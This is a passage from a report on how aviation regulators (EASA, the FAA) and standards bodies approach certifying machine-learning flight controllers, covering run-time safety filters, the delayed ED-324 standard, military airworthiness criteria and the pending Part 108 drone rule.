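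EASA also proposes credit for a "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could fall by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A reduction from level B to level C would matter a great deal as long as the available methods go no higher than level C.

"Monitoring" can also mean checking a system's performance after it enters service. EASA's conference paper advises authorities to ask how an operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. These checks could reveal that a fleet's network is performing worse, but they wouldn't stop a particular drone from flying above its ceiling.

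### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA is gaining experience from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the first approvals will be for learned systems. A learned controller therefore has a possible route to approval, but one that learns in flight, like the F-15's, does not yet.

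Collins Aerospace has already taken a small network through this process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose this function because it was level D and the pilot would make the final decision. Collins described the network's design, operational design domain, training data and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations and recorded this in an approved Issue Paper, the FAA's counterpart to a Certification Review Item. Cofer, who works for Collins, wrote this account with Bezzecchi and Fabre.

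The case shows that an authority can accept a neural network without rewriting its regulations. But it provides little evidence about a network that steers the aircraft, because this one recommended altitudes, and a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. The network also had to meet the normal requirements even though it was only one part of a larger program.

The FAA's main interest is in the finished network. It has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements:

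- **Precision:** how closely the output matches the expected output in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the network does inside and outside its operational design domain.
- **Expected error:** a statistical estimate of the error in use.
- **Confidence:** a statistical measure of how good the output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

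Boeing's smaller Caravan network would probably be too sensitive to its inputs, because tiny changes could reverse the direction of its turns. Proof tools can find such cases, so verification suits this approach well.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which the US government published in June, assesses run-time assurance as one way to reduce the risk from learned systems, but it also recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring. It concludes that safety-critical use will require significant advances in assurance and certification. The research ended in September 2024, so these findings predate the latest European proposals.

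### The missing international standard

EASA and the FAA usually avoid duplicate approvals by accepting the same technical standards. DO-178C, for example, has a European equivalent, ED-12C. For machine learning, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint document, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

The document is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026. An earlier ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

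Even when it appears, the first edition will leave out most of the difficult cases. The 2025 draft had these limits:

| Subject | First edition |
|---|---|
| Training | Supervised and offline only |
| Learning in service | Excluded |
| Reinforcement learning | Left for the second edition |
| Assurance level | C or lower |
| Information security and human factors | Excluded |

By 30 June 2027, EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Until then, the standard has no agreed provision for the Caravan's training method. An engineer could train a second network to copy the Caravan's controller from labelled examples, which might satisfy the rule on training methods. But the original controller would supply the labels, so the engineer would still have to show that its decisions were right.

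A network that copies the ACAS X table learns offline from labelled examples, as the draft requires, but Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong advisory could lead to a catastrophe. A risk that severe would normally call for an assurance level above C.

The authorities also disagree about what the standard should emphasise. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the standard's focus on the development process instead of the finished network. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support the European rules. If the two authorities cannot agree on one method, manufacturers may have to certify the same controller twice.

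### A filtered network and the US military criteria

Rowanhill and colleagues worked through in detail the argument for trusting a monitor. They compared a neural controller design with MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria. The design includes the network, a safety filter, a data recorder and a component that sets the operating mode.

They examined the criteria relevant to autonomous control in Sections 14 and 15, which deal with system safety and software. For most of these, they judged that the handbook's usual methods would be practical. They identified two exceptions, both of which would have required complete verification of the network:

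- **Criterion 14.3.3** requires engineers to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards.
- **Criterion 15.2.3** requires a plan for verifying all the functions of the integrated system.

For these two criteria, an argument about the filter replaced direct verification of the network. Every command passes through the filter, which releases only commands that keep the aircraft within its limits. The argument holds if the filter can always find such a command in time, its barrier conditions are correct, and the aircraft can satisfy all those conditions at once. Engineers must then show that the software and hardware carry out the design without faults.

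Each step needs its own evidence. The table lists some of the claims about the barrier conditions, with examples of what an engineer would have to settle in the case of the drone's ceiling.

| Claim | Evidence required | Question for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is correct | Specification, peer review and the authority's sign-off | Does 120 m mean height above the ground or above the take-off point? |
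| The vehicle model is adequate | Review and more detailed simulation | Can the drone brake at 4 m/s² with a full load? |
| The disturbance model is adequate | Table of limits, published research and expert review | How strong an updraught could the drone meet? |
| Delays are known | Documentation | Can the response ever take longer than 0.3 seconds? |
| The filter works in unusual cases | Analysis, expert review and plots of the response | What happens if the ground drops away during a climb? |

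The authority's sign-off on the limit is especially useful, because a regulator who reviews the formula could catch a misread rule.

Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence, although the categories in their summary table add up to 55, including one goal left for the user to satisfy. The largest category is mathematical analysis, with 11 items, and other large ones cover the system's assumptions and the inputs to its simulations. The monitor therefore replaces an impractical verification task with a long but more conventional one.

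Their work shows how an applicant could make the argument, but not that an authority would accept it. The design was abstract and not tied to a particular aircraft, and the analysis did not lead to a certificate. Rowanhill and colleagues also cite a 2017 analysis by Dillsaver, Clark and Zhang, which reached a similar conclusion for a simple adaptive controller with a switching monitor.

### What a monitor does not discharge

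A filter satisfies criterion 14.3.3 only for the hazards that its limits cover. Suppose a filter enforces a drone's altitude ceiling and keeps the drone out of closed areas. The network could still fly the drone back and forth until the battery ran out, even if every command stayed within both limits. To rule out that hazard, the engineers would have to add a limit on remaining energy or provide separate evidence about the network.

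Rowanhill and colleagues had no such reservation about criterion 15.2.3. But they classify every part of the design except the recorder as supporting safety, so even with the filter, the network's software must meet the other applicable criteria. They did not have time to analyse several important parts of the handbook, including Sections 4 and 6, which concern the aircraft's systems and control behaviour. A filter might keep an aircraft within its limits while making it oscillate, as one did on the modified F-16.

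A civil applicant would face similar gaps. EASA's objectives require evidence that the network performs its intended function, and a record of the monitor's interventions cannot show this, because a drone can hover safely without ever delivering its parcel. The monitor also provides no evidence about the quality of the training data and doesn't explain the network's decisions to the people who supervise it. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues list run-time monitors and formal proofs among the methods that EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence, so a monitor may eventually count towards some of the objectives.

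The monitor may help certification most by lowering the assurance level the network needs. In conventional aircraft design, one part of a function can sometimes have a lower level if an independent part protects against its failure. With a level A monitor, a safety assessment might assign the network level C, which is within the limit of the planned standard. The applicant would have to show that the monitor and the network are independent, and they might not be if they share an altimeter. The network would still have to meet every requirement for level C.

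### Waiting for Part 108

American drone makers are also waiting for the final version of Part 108, which CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes as a way to fly routine long-distance missions without a separate waiver for each. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025 but missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to the dispute over whether crewed aircraft should sometimes give way to drones.

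The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), and it was still there in early December. Until the government publishes the text, engineers can prepare evidence about a drone's braking, sensors and recovery manoeuvres, but they cannot ask the FAA to approve a final right-of-way formula.

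The 2025 proposal would let manufacturers declare that a drone meets FAA-accepted industry standards instead of obtaining a conventional type certificate. If the final rule keeps this process and the FAA accepts a standard for monitors, such as ASTM F3269-21, for use in it, meeting that standard could become part of getting a drone approved.
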